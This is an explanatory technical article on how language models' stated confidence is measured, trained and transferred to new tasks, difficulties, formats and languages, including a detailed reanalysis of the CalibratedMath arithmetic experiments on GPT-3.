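# How learned verbal calibration transfers to new tasks, harder problems, formats and languages

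## Stated confidence, calibration and the ways a test can differ from training

Verbal calibration is a language model's ability to state accurately, in its reply, how likely its answer is to be right. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. If a user asks for the capital of Australia and a confidence level, a model might write "Canberra, 95%". The 95% is a stated confidence, which can also be expressed in words such as "fairly sure". A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level.

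Few models have this skill by default, but researchers have known since 2022 that training can produce it. The training uses a particular set of questions. Users then ask about other subjects, in other formats and languages, and developers continue training the model for other purposes. The skill's practical value therefore depends on transfer, meaning whether it still works under conditions unlike those in training.

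### What a model does when it states a confidence

A model writes its reply one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities reflect the model's confidence in a particular wording. A true claim that can be phrased in twenty ways may therefore leave each phrasing with a low probability, as Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) pointed out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. A stated confidence, which the model writes in its reply, concerns the claim itself, and users can get one even from a commercial model whose owner hides the token probabilities. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to write such confidences, apparently the first successful attempt to do so.

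A model's stated confidence can reflect internal information about its answer, so training has more to work with than a habit of phrasing. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, gathers this information while it processes the answer, stores it at the line break just after the answer, and retrieves it when it writes the confidence. In one experiment, they replaced the internal activity at that line break in a high-confidence question with the activity from a low-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and the answer had not changed. The stored information also accounted for differences in stated confidence that token probabilities could not explain.

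Without confidence fine-tuning (further training meant to make stated confidence match accuracy), models mostly use a few values on the 0–100 scale. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five. Dai and Wang (2026) tested six newer models in *Beyond 0–100* and found that each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95 and was right on 85% of those questions.

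Small models can be worse. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven open models 524 trivia questions and found that, on average, 91.7% of their stated confidences were 95% or higher. Two of the models never stated a confidence below 50%. Cacioli argues that rescaling the confidences afterwards can't fix this, because they don't contain the distinctions that rescaling would need. Confidences that barely vary will also be too high on some questions and too low on others. Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found this pattern in commercial models, which were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones.

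### Calibration and discrimination

A model is perfectly calibrated if $\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$ for every $p$ between 0 and 1. Discrimination, a separate property, is how well the model's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, whether or not the stated numbers match its accuracy.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in the bin:

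$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

Zero is perfect. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Among all pairs of one right and one wrong answer, AUROC is the share in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) also uses this interpretation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower Brier score is better.

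Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right, with these confidences:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.20 |
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.15 |
| 80% | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0.80 |

With one bin per value, the ECE is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.30. For the AUROC, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Each right answer at 95% beats three of the wrong ones and ties with the fourth, which gives 3.5 points. Each right answer at 90% beats the two wrong answers at 80%, ties with one and loses to one, which gives 2.5 points. The total is 3 × 3.5 + 3 × 2.5 = 18, so the AUROC is 18/24 = 0.75.

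Now give all ten answers the same confidence, 60%, which is the model's average accuracy. They fall into a single bin with confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.6, so the ECE is exactly zero. Every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. A user who wanted to know which answers to double-check has lost the one useful hint in the original numbers, namely that both of the 80% answers were wrong. Compare a third version, which lowers each original confidence by 30 points:

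| Version | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.303 |
| 60% for every answer | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.240 |
| Each confidence 30 points lower | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.213 |

Subtracting 30 points from each confidence does not change the order of the answers, so the AUROC stays the same. The constant confidence scores better on ECE, while the lowered confidences score better on the Brier score, which mixes calibration with discrimination. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, a weakness that *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) acknowledges. Putting all ten lowered confidences into one wide bin reduces their ECE from 0.20 to zero, because their average of 60% equals the accuracy.

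Real measurements can also show similar calibration error but different discrimination. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), three confidence signals had ECEs of 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, too close to tell apart statistically. But the signal based on behavioural consensus had more than double the resolution of stated confidence, where resolution is the part of the Brier score that reflects discrimination. The three ECEs come from different sets of questions, which weakens the comparison somewhat.

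Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use the constant predictor to argue that calibration is not enough. They also point out that calibration depends on the questions as well as the model. The constant 60% is perfectly calibrated on the ten answers above but 30 points too high on a set where the model gets 30% right. An accuracy shift, meaning a change between training and test questions in how often the model answers correctly, is therefore enough to make the probabilities miscalibrated.

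Training needs a score that rewards honest numbers. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability, and strictly proper if no other statement does as well. The Brier score passes. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states $q$, the expected score is

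$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2,$$

which is lowest at $q = p$. Without the squares the rule fails: the expected absolute difference for an answer with a 60% chance is lowest when the model states 100%.

### Three kinds of training

Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides later training into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. All three can change the model's stated confidence.

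In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example texts, each made of a question, an answer and a confidence label. The label is hard to choose because an answer is either right or wrong, and its probability of being right cannot be observed. Lin and colleagues used the model's accuracy on each type of question. This is crude, because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong and so even "10 × 10 = 100" may get a low label. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, instead sampled several answers to every question and measured how many agreed with the most common one. They converted that agreement into a probability by checking how often answers with the same level of agreement were right, and added a little noise so that the model would not memorise a few fixed values. The trained model states its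 confidence in a single reply, without repeated sampling. Another method trains a correctness classifier on questions paired with the model's own answers, each marked right or wrong. The classifier outputs a probability separately from the reply.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. In correctness-only reinforcement learning (often called RLVR), a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as knowledge, and stated confidence has no effect. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the Brier score from that reward. An answer with probability $p$ of being right, stated honestly, then scores $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average, so the model does best by choosing its most likely answer and stating the true probability. Not every proper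 scoring rule has this property. With a logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, a coin-flip answer at 50% gets 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, less than the zero for a certainly wrong answer at 0%, so training could favour deliberate errors. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the initial clustering of stated confidences at high values can limit what the reward achieves, because the model learns only from confidences it actually writes.

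Preference training uses judgements of which of two replies is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict those judgements, and the language model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. Preference training mostly aims to improve style and helpfulness, but it can change confidence as a side effect. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models consistently rated a reply higher when it carried a high confidence score than when the same reply carried a low one, even if the original judges had rejected the reply. This may partly explain why chatbots are overconfident to begin with.

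### What can change between training and test

A test is in-distribution if its questions are of the kind used in training, and out-of-distribution if they are not. "Not of that kind" covers several different changes:

- The subject may be new. Steyvers and colleagues trained on academic questions, school mathematics and trivia, then tested on medicine, law and popular misconceptions.
- The questions may be harder or easier for the model. GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the arithmetic that Lin and colleagues trained on and 65% on one of their test sets.
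- The answer may take another format, such as a free-form phrase in place of a choice among options, or a question with many right answers in place of one.
- The model may have to report confidence in a new way: in words, on a scale from 0 to 9, or by picking which of two questions it is more likely to get right. Even the scale matters. Every model that Dai and Wang tested made better use of what it knew on a 0–20 scale than on 0–100.
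- The language may change.
- The questions may stay the same while the model changes, because a developer has trained it further for some other purpose.

A test usually differs from training in several of these ways at once. When Lin and colleagues trained a model on addition and subtraction and tested it on questions such as "name any prime number below 208", the mathematical concepts, the number of right answers and the difficulty all changed. If calibration drops on such a test, we cannot tell which change caused the drop.

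A fair transfer test needs the untrained model's score on the same questions, because starting points differ. In the tests by Steyvers and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini had an ECE of 0.75 on school mathematics and 0.10 on popular misconceptions before training. An ECE of 0.15 after training would be a large improvement on the mathematics but worse than the starting point on the misconceptions. Where reinforcement learning has also changed the answers, the comparison should include a model trained only for correctness, as in the work of Damani and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues, because higher accuracy reduces overconfidence even if the model still writes 95% every time.

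The test also needs a constant-confidence baseline. Lin and colleagues chose the constant that scored best on the training questions and used it on the test questions. A stricter baseline uses the model's accuracy on the test set, which gives an ECE of zero, though nobody knows that accuracy in advance. Training can produce a model that behaves much like this baseline. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes a method that, when labels were scarce, reached a low ECE but a comparatively weak AUROC, which suggests it had learned little beyond the model's average accuracy.

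In-distribution scores should be reported with out-of-distribution ones, because out-of-distribution scores alone can't distinguish a skill that failed to transfer from one the model never learned. Both sets should cover calibration and discrimination. It also helps to look at the raw confidences before computing any scores. Cacioli rejects a set of confidences if it contains fewer than three distinct values, or if more than 95% of them lie on the same side of 50%. The seven small models in that study had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.68, but for most of them this apparently modest skill depended on the 3% to 13% of replies in which the model stated a confidence below 95%.

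## Theory: why ranking can carry over when the probabilities do not

A shift in accuracy can leave a model's stated probabilities miscalibrated without changing its ranking of answers. Bayes' rule explains why and gives the size of the error.

### The effect of an accuracy shift

Suppose the model has some internal signal $s$ about an answer, such as how clearly that answer beats the alternatives. The odds that the answer is right are

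$$\frac{\Pr(\text{right}\mid s)}{\Pr(\text{wrong}\mid s)} = \frac{\Pr(s\mid\text{right})}{\Pr(s\mid\text{wrong})}\times\frac{\Pr(\text{right})}{\Pr(\text{wrong})}.$$

The first factor on the right-hand side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strong the signal is as evidence. The second is the prior odds, which depend only on average accuracy. Calibration training teaches the model the product of the two, so the average accuracy on the training questions becomes part of every confidence the model states.

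A signal that is present for 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has a likelihood ratio of 4 when present and 1/4 when absent. If the model got 20% of its training questions right, the prior odds were 1/4. When the signal is present, the odds become 4 × 1/4 = 1, so the model learns to say 50%. On a new set where it gets 65% right, the odds should be 4 × 65/35 ≈ 7.4, or about 88%, but the model still says 50%. (GPT-3 faced an accuracy gap of about this size in one of the arithmetic tests by Lin and colleagues.) A model that got 80% of its training questions right learns odds of 4 × 4 = 16, or 94%, but if its accuracy on the new set is 40%, the right figure is about 73%.

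| Accuracy in training → test | Signal | Model says | Right figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% → 65% | present | 50% | 88% |
| | absent | 6% | 32% |
| 80% → 40% | present | 94% | 73% |
| | absent | 50% | 14% |

The ECE rises from zero to 0.33 in the first case and to 0.29 in the second. The AUROC stays at 0.80 in both because it compares right answers with wrong ones and does not depend on how many there are of each. The same reasoning fits the finding that calibration in other languages improves with similarity in accuracy.

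Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so an accuracy shift changes the correct log-odds of every answer by the same amount (+2.0 in the first case and −1.8 in the second). This leaves the order of the answers unchanged. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) uses this form for medical classifiers and notes that the same error in log-odds can produce a larger or smaller error in probability. In the first case, an answer with a likelihood ratio of 4 is off by 38 percentage points, but one with a ratio of 100 is off by only 3.

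In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) considered this problem for classifiers trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy people and then applied to a population with a different rate of disease. On a diabetes dataset where the true rate was 20%, adjusting the outputs by Bayes' rule raised accuracy from 67.4% to 78.3%. They also gave a way to estimate the new rate without labels, by repeatedly adjusting the probabilities and averaging them. With the resulting estimate of 24.8%, accuracy was 76.3%.

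For a language model, the two classes would be "right" and "wrong", and the method would estimate accuracy on new questions without an answer key. But it needs probabilities that were roughly correct under the training conditions. When the model is miscalibrated, *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) therefore treats the method as a correction to test, with no guarantee. The method also cannot change a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, which is a problem for models that write 100 on most questions.

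### When the signal changes too

The derivation assumes that the signal is as common among right answers on the new questions as on the old ones, and likewise among wrong answers. Suppose the new questions play on popular misconceptions, so that the signal is present for 60% of wrong answers instead of 20%. The likelihood ratio then drops from 4 to 1.3 and the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.60. If the signal is present for 90% of wrong answers, the AUROC is 0.45, which is worse than guessing. In these cases the ranking gets worse as well as the probabilities, and adjusting for average accuracy cannot correct it.

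The typical signal among wrong answers can change even if each kind of error produces the same signals as before, because the mix of errors can change. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* treats each class as a mixture of subclasses whose shares may change. Wrong answers, for instance, include blind guesses, slips and misconceptions picked up from the training text, and a new test may have a larger share of misconceptions.

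Some evidence suggests that signals do change in this way. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a method that estimates confidence from agreement between repeated answers. One version, which relied on token probabilities, had a low ECE in-distribution but did worse than unadjusted token probabilities on different mathematics questions, probably because the relationship between token probability and agreement differed between the two datasets.

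Accuracy can also fall because the new set has more questions on which the model is uncertain, a case known as covariate shift. Consider again the model trained at 80% accuracy, whose stated confidence is 94% with the signal and 50% without it. Suppose those two figures remain correct, but the signal is now present on 23% of questions, down from 68%. Accuracy falls to 60%, average confidence falls with it, and calibration stays perfect. But the AUROC drops from 0.80 to 0.66, because most answers now have the same stated confidence of 50%. This is the reverse of the earlier pattern, and the Bayes correction would make calibration worse here. The size of an accuracy gap is therefore not enough to predict how far off the stated confidences will be.

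### The limit of the scoring-rule guarantee

Methods such as *ConfTuner* (2025), which trains stated confidence with the Brier score, rely on that score being proper. Properness is a guarantee about the expected score, which is an average over the training questions. A type of question that never appears in training doesn't affect that average, so two models can have identical training scores and state very different confidences on it. The theorem behind rewarding correctness and calibration together has the same limit.

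In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no remapping of its confidences would lower its loss on that same set. For example, a model that is right on 60% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence could lower its loss by moving the 70% down to 60%. Nakkiran and colleagues define confidence as the share of repeated answers that agree in meaning with the most common one, but they extend the result to other forms of calibration and to any proper scoring rule.

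The researchers acknowledge that the theorem does not show that a model calibrated on one set of questions will be calibrated on another. They found that models trained only to predict text were nearly always well calibrated on four sets of questions, from trivia to competition mathematics, as long as the models answered without first reasoning in writing. They suggest that these models behave as if they had trained on the questions because their training text is so large and varied. That argument is much weaker for models fine-tuned to state their confidence on a few thousand questions of one kind.

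A model can be calibrated on a mixture of two sets without being calibrated on each of them. If a mixture has equal numbers of questions from the 20% and 65% sets above, and the model cannot tell the sets apart, its calibrated answer when the signal is present is 75%. The right figures are 50% for the 20% set and 88% for the 65% set. Nakkiran and colleagues show that a model is calibrated on both sets only if no remapping of its probabilities would help on either set alone. In practice, the model has to recognise which kind of question it is facing. Varied training data can help with this, but only for kinds of question that are in the data or similar to those that are.

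Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, showed the limit in practice with image classifiers. They used temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by one constant to make its probabilities less or more extreme. They chose the constant using undistorted images and tested on images with 16 types of distortion at five strengths. ECE was low for mild distortions but rose substantially for stronger ones. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, were better calibrated on the distorted images.

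### What the model may have learned

Good calibration on the training questions does not reveal how the model achieves it. Three quite different skills could produce it:

| What the model learned | On an unfamiliar type of question | On harder questions of a familiar type |
|---|---|---|
| Its typical accuracy on each type of question | Confidence hardly varies, so AUROC is near 0.5 | Confidence stays the same and is now too high |
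| Surface marks of difficulty, such as long numbers or rare names | Ranking works only if the same marks still go with errors | Confidence falls if the questions look harder |
| A reading of its own uncertainty | Ranking carries over, though the probabilities may need a shift | Confidence falls as far as the uncertainty rises |

A model that always states its average accuracy on the question's type is calibrated. If the training labels are also averages by type, as in the work of Lin and colleagues, this model fits them perfectly, so training does not reward distinguishing right from wrong answers within a type. If each label instead marks one answer as right or wrong, a model that can also make that distinction gets a better Brier score.

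Typical accuracy goes a long way on standard tests. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, trained a predictor that saw only the question, as encoded by a tiny text model, and had to guess whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. Its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets, although it had no access to Llama at all. They then split one of these datasets, ParaRel, so that training and test questions came from different domains:

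| Predictor's input | AUROC, same domains | AUROC, new domains |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Llama's internal activity | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Token probabilities of a one-word answer | 0.69 | 0.73 |

The token probabilities, which come closest to measuring uncertainty directly, did worst on the ordinary test and best on the new domains. The predictor with access to Llama's internal activity had apparently also learned a good deal about domains. A model that learns to state its confidence could take the same shortcut of relying on the domain, although none of these predictors is itself a stated confidence.

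Evidence that models have private access to their own uncertainty is mixed. A model with such access should predict its own errors better than another model can. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict which exam questions each would get right. Given the answers, Qwen made better predictions for both models, probably because it had learned more of the material. Given only the questions, neither model had an advantage in predicting its own results. Xiao and colleagues also found that an answer's phrasing helped considerably in predicting whether it was correct.

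Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such comparisons can hide private knowledge, because models tend to fail on the same questions. Their three models were right or wrong together on 75% to 80% of questions. On the rest, classifiers using a model's own internal activity beat those using another model's by about 5% on factual questions, but had no consistent advantage in mathematics. Models therefore seem to have a small private signal for recalled facts. The signal's small size need not prevent transfer, because a model that judges its answers by what it knows of the subject is using a skill that other models share, and that skill may also work on new questions.

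### Refitting on the new questions

A simple test can show which part of the skill failed. It fits a correction to the stated confidences using some graded answers to the new questions, then measures calibration on the remaining answers. The correction can be an offset added to every log-odds, a temperature that divides them, or both (Platt scaling). If only accuracy has shifted, an offset is the right correction. A temperature alone cannot repair the first example above, because it leaves a confidence of 50% at 50%. Neither changes the order of the answers. If the refit repairs calibration and AUROC is as high as it was in-distribution, only the probabilities had failed.

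Xiao and colleagues trained a correctness classifier on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and tested it on TriviaQA. It ranked answers about as well as a classifier trained on TriviaQA itself (AUROC 0.896 against 0.895), but its probabilities were less well calibrated (ECE 0.105 against 0.023). Refitting the probabilities with 5% of the TriviaQA data, using a more flexible curve than a single offset, lowered the ECE to 0.031 and left the AUROC unchanged.

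Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result in *Pinocchio* with a classifier that judges other models' answers. When they left whole domains out of its training, refitting on about 100 graded answers from the missing domain was enough to cut its ECE from 0.271 to 0.050. But the classifier also ranked answers less well there than on familiar domains, and refitting could not restore the ranking.

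The AUROC check is essential because refitting can make even a poor signal look calibrated. In the misconception example above, Platt scaling would bring the ECE to zero while the AUROC stayed at 0.60. A single offset could not bring the ECE to zero there, so it is the stricter test. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) studied models that interpret another model's internal activity, and found that refitting gave a low ECE to nearly every confidence measure, including some that had been higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Hayes and colleagues similarly found that Platt scaling cut the ECE of ordinary stated confidence from 0.299 to 0.034, although its AUROC was only 0.61.

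Refitting does not always need graded answers. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) examined models trained repeatedly on their own output and found that temperature and discrimination changed independently. In one case, replacing an outdated temperature with one chosen without labels reduced ECE from 0.147 to 0.094. Refitting with labels can fail if there are too few. In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (2024), a temperature chosen on a handful of graded examples did no better than leaving the model unchanged, so a failed refit on so small a sample is not evidence that the ranking no longer holds. A single temperature for all kinds of question also worked less well than separate corrections, as expected if accuracy shifts by a different amount in each.

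## A closed arithmetic suite: the first controlled test

Arithmetic is convenient for testing transfer because a program can generate the questions, mark the answers and vary the difficulty in known steps. Lin and colleagues built CalibratedMath, a suite of 21 types of arithmetic question. They trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on some types and tested it on the others. GPT-3 made mistakes that few people would make, such as answering 6 + 5 + 7 with 17, so it couldn't state its confidence accurately by copying how confident people sound about similar sums.

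The researchers collected GPT-3's answers before training it and kept them fixed, so training could change only the confidence attached to each answer. Any improvement in the scores therefore can't come from better answers, as it could in many later studies.

### The questions and the labels

Each question type has up to 24 sub-tasks, which differ in the number of digits and in how the numbers are written (1000 or 1,000, for example).

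| Set | Types | Sub-tasks | Examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-subtract (training) | 7 | 109 | 14 + 27; round 10,248 to the nearest 10; continue 4, 14, 24, 34 | 26% |
| Multiply-divide (test) | 8 | 71 | 8 × 64; 515 mod 8; 25% of 1,024 | 18% |
| Multi-answer (test) | 6 | 16 | any prime below 100; two numbers that sum to 25 | 58% |

The average accuracies follow from the scores of the constant baseline described below. They differ from the published figures of 21% and 65%, which are medians across sub-tasks. By these averages, Multiply-divide is a little harder than the training set and Multi-answer is much easier. The training set is less varied than its seven types suggest, since 96 of its 109 sub-tasks are plain additions and subtractions in two wordings.

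Lin and colleagues took 100 questions from each training sub-task, which gave roughly 10,000 examples. Each example contained a question, GPT-3's answer and a confidence label equal to GPT-3's accuracy on the question's sub-task. For example, the correct answer 952 − 55 = 897 had the label 61%, and the wrong answer 6 + 5 + 7 = 17 had the label 36%.

When Lin, Hilton and Evans summarised the paper on the forum LessWrong, a reader said they had expected the training to mark each answer right or wrong and use a proper scoring rule. The reply was that this would have required reinforcement learning for stated confidence, and that OpenAI's training service made supervised learning easier. *ConfTuner* later applied one such rule, the Brier score, directly in supervised training, without substitute labels for confidence.

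The substitute labels penalise a model for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones within a sub-task, and this effect appeared during training. After a while, the model's Brier score on the training questions stopped improving or got worse, even as the model continued to fit the labels more closely. The researchers therefore stopped training after about 2,700 examples.

They also trained a version that chose among five words, each standing for a range of 20 percentage points. They used the names "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom" because ordered words such as "low" and "high" worked very slightly worse. The model had to learn from the examples alone which name meant high confidence.

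### Results on the two test sets

Lin and colleagues compared stated confidence with three alternatives:

- Answer probability is the normalised probability that GPT-3, without further training, assigns to the tokens of its answer.
- True/false probability is the probability of the word "True" after the question and answer. For this they trained GPT-3 on the same questions, but with each answer marked right or wrong.
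- The constant baseline gives every answer the confidence that scored best on the training set, about 26%.

The table shows their results for confidence stated as a number. Squared error is the Brier score times 100. Calibration error is the ECE in percentage points, computed with the same number of answers in each bin.

| Confidence measure | Multi-answer: squared error | Multi-answer: calibration error | Multiply-divide: squared error | Multiply-divide: calibration error |
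|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Answer probability | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| True/false probability | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| Constant | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

The paper concludes that stated confidence "generalizes well to both eval sets". This is fair for Multi-answer, where stated confidence scored clearly best on both measures. The stated confidence was still too low, as Bayes' rule predicts when accuracy rises. If it was too low in every bin, it averaged about 41%, roughly halfway between the model's training accuracy of 26% and the correct average of 58%.

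On Multiply-divide the claim is hard to defend. Stated confidence only matched the constant on squared error, and its calibration error was more than twice the constant's. The researchers note that a constant should do well here because accuracy changed little. But a small change in accuracy should have made the test easy for the trained model too, and both of the other probabilities comfortably beat stated confidence. In their abstract, the researchers are more careful and call the model "moderately calibrated" under distribution shift.

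The constant is also a weak baseline on Multi-answer, because it is 31 points too low. A constant set to the accuracy on the test questions would have a squared error of 24.4 on Multi-answer and 14.6 on Multiply-divide. Compared with this stricter baseline, stated confidence has a higher error on Multiply-divide and a lower error on Multi-answer, though its advantage on Multi-answer is much smaller than it was over the original constant.

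### Separating the level from the information

Lin and colleagues did not report AUROC, so the table does not directly show whether stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, but their figures allow a rough check. Shifting the confidences in each bin so that their average matches the bin's accuracy lowers the squared error by the average squared gap between the two. That reduction is at least the square of the average gap. For stated confidence on Multi-answer, the average gap is 0.164 and its square is 0.027, or 2.7 on the table's scale, so the squared error falls from 22.0 to 19.3 or less.

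| Squared error after correction (at most) | Multi-answer | Multiply-divide |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 19.3 | 11.9 |
| Answer probability | 26.0 | 9.5 |
| True/false probability | 19.0 | 11.2 |
| Best possible constant | 24.4 | 14.6 |

The correction uses the test answers, so it makes every method look somewhat better. Even so, the corrected error of stated confidence is well below that of the best constant on both sets, so stated confidence did carry information about which answers were right. It did poorly on Multiply-divide mostly because its probabilities were at the wrong overall level. The same is true of the true/false probability on Multi-answer, which barely beat the constant before correction (33.7 against 34.1) but is about as good as stated confidence after it. Lin and colleagues suggest that the true/false probability was harder to keep from overfitting because they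 had no comparable signal for when to stop training.

The answer probability has a different problem on Multi-answer, where a question can have many correct answers. For example, there are 46 primes below 208, so a model that can identify them all may give each a probability of only about 2%. The low probability then reflects the number of correct answers, not uncertainty about any of them.

Newer models have the same difficulty. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) wrote 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six correct answers, including some on prime numbers. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B rose from 48% to 62%, but confidence based on agreement between repeated answers fell from 51% to 36%. Stated confidence fell only from 95% to 92%, though this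 model had no confidence fine-tuning and its stated confidence was a poor guide to whether its answers were correct, with an AUROC of 0.58 on the single-answer questions. Stated confidence therefore has a natural advantage over the answer probability on Multi-answer, so beating the answer probability there is weaker evidence of transfer than the table suggests.

### Reversing the training set

In an additional experiment, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on Multiply-divide and tested it on the other two sets. On Add-subtract, stated numbers had a squared error of 17.0, against 20.1 for the constant, although the untrained answer probability did better still (15.5). On Multi-answer the results were much worse than before:

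| Tested on Multi-answer | Trained on Add-subtract | Trained on Multiply-divide |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in accuracy from training to test | 31 points | 40 points |
| Stated numbers: calibration error | 16.4 | 40.7 |
| Stated numbers: squared error | 22.0 | 36.3 |
| Stated numbers: squared error after correction (at most) | 19.3 | 19.7 |

The paper's main text describes this as generalising "reasonably well", but the calibration error of 40.7 is slightly worse than the constant's 39.5, and the squared error of 36.3 is barely better than the untrained answer probability's 37.4. The version with five words did best of any method in this test, with a squared error of 30.5 and a calibration error of 30.2, but it was still far from calibrated.

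The last row of the table shows that nearly all of the deterioration was in the overall level of the probabilities. If the model trained on Multiply-divide was underconfident in every bin on Multi-answer, its average confidence there was about 17%, almost exactly its training accuracy. Its confidence had apparently not risen to match the easier questions.

Part of the explanation may be that labels above 50% were rare in Multiply-divide. Lin and colleagues suspect that the trained model writes a percentage only if that percentage appeared in training. Such a model can rank answers well and still be unable to write 90%. A training set on any subject would remove this obstacle if it covered the whole range of confidences.

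### Why some of it transferred

The researchers considered three explanations for the transfer they found. One was that GPT-3 had simply learned to report its answer probability in words. They rejected this because stated confidence did much better than answer probability on Multi-answer, and because the errors of the two measures on Multiply-divide were only moderately correlated across sub-tasks. The Multiply-divide scores also support the rejection. Answer probability had a squared error of 10.4 there, while GPT-3's stated confidence had an error of 15.5, so the trained model would have done better by reporting its answer probability faithfully than it did without making full use of that information.

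Another possibility was that GPT-3 had learned surface signs of difficulty. To test this, the researchers trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on the same labels, using only the number of digits, the operation and the number format as inputs. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict whether an answer was right. Its input was GPT-3's embedding of the question and answer, a list of numbers that represents the text.

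The paper's table for this comparison gives different scores for the fine-tuned model from those in its main results. The appendix explains the difference, since the same scores appear there for the version with five words. Both versions belong in the comparison:

| Predictor | Multi-answer: squared error | Multi-answer: calibration error | Multiply-divide: squared error | Multiply-divide: calibration error |
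|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, five words | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Stated confidence, numbers | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Surface features | 29.7 | 31.2 | 17.7 | 18.5 |
| Linear probe | 31.2 | 30.1 | 14.0 | 14.2 |

Stated confidence had a lower squared error than the surface features in every case, but the margin depended on whether it was stated in words or numbers. On Multi-answer, the five words were only 0.7 points ahead, while numbers were well ahead. On Multiply-divide, numbers were slightly worse calibrated than the surface features. Correcting the level narrows the gap on Multi-answer, where the surface features then have a squared error of 20.0 or less, close to the 19.3 for stated numbers. Digit counts and number formats may therefore explain much of the information that GPT-3's stated confidence seemed to carry about those questions.

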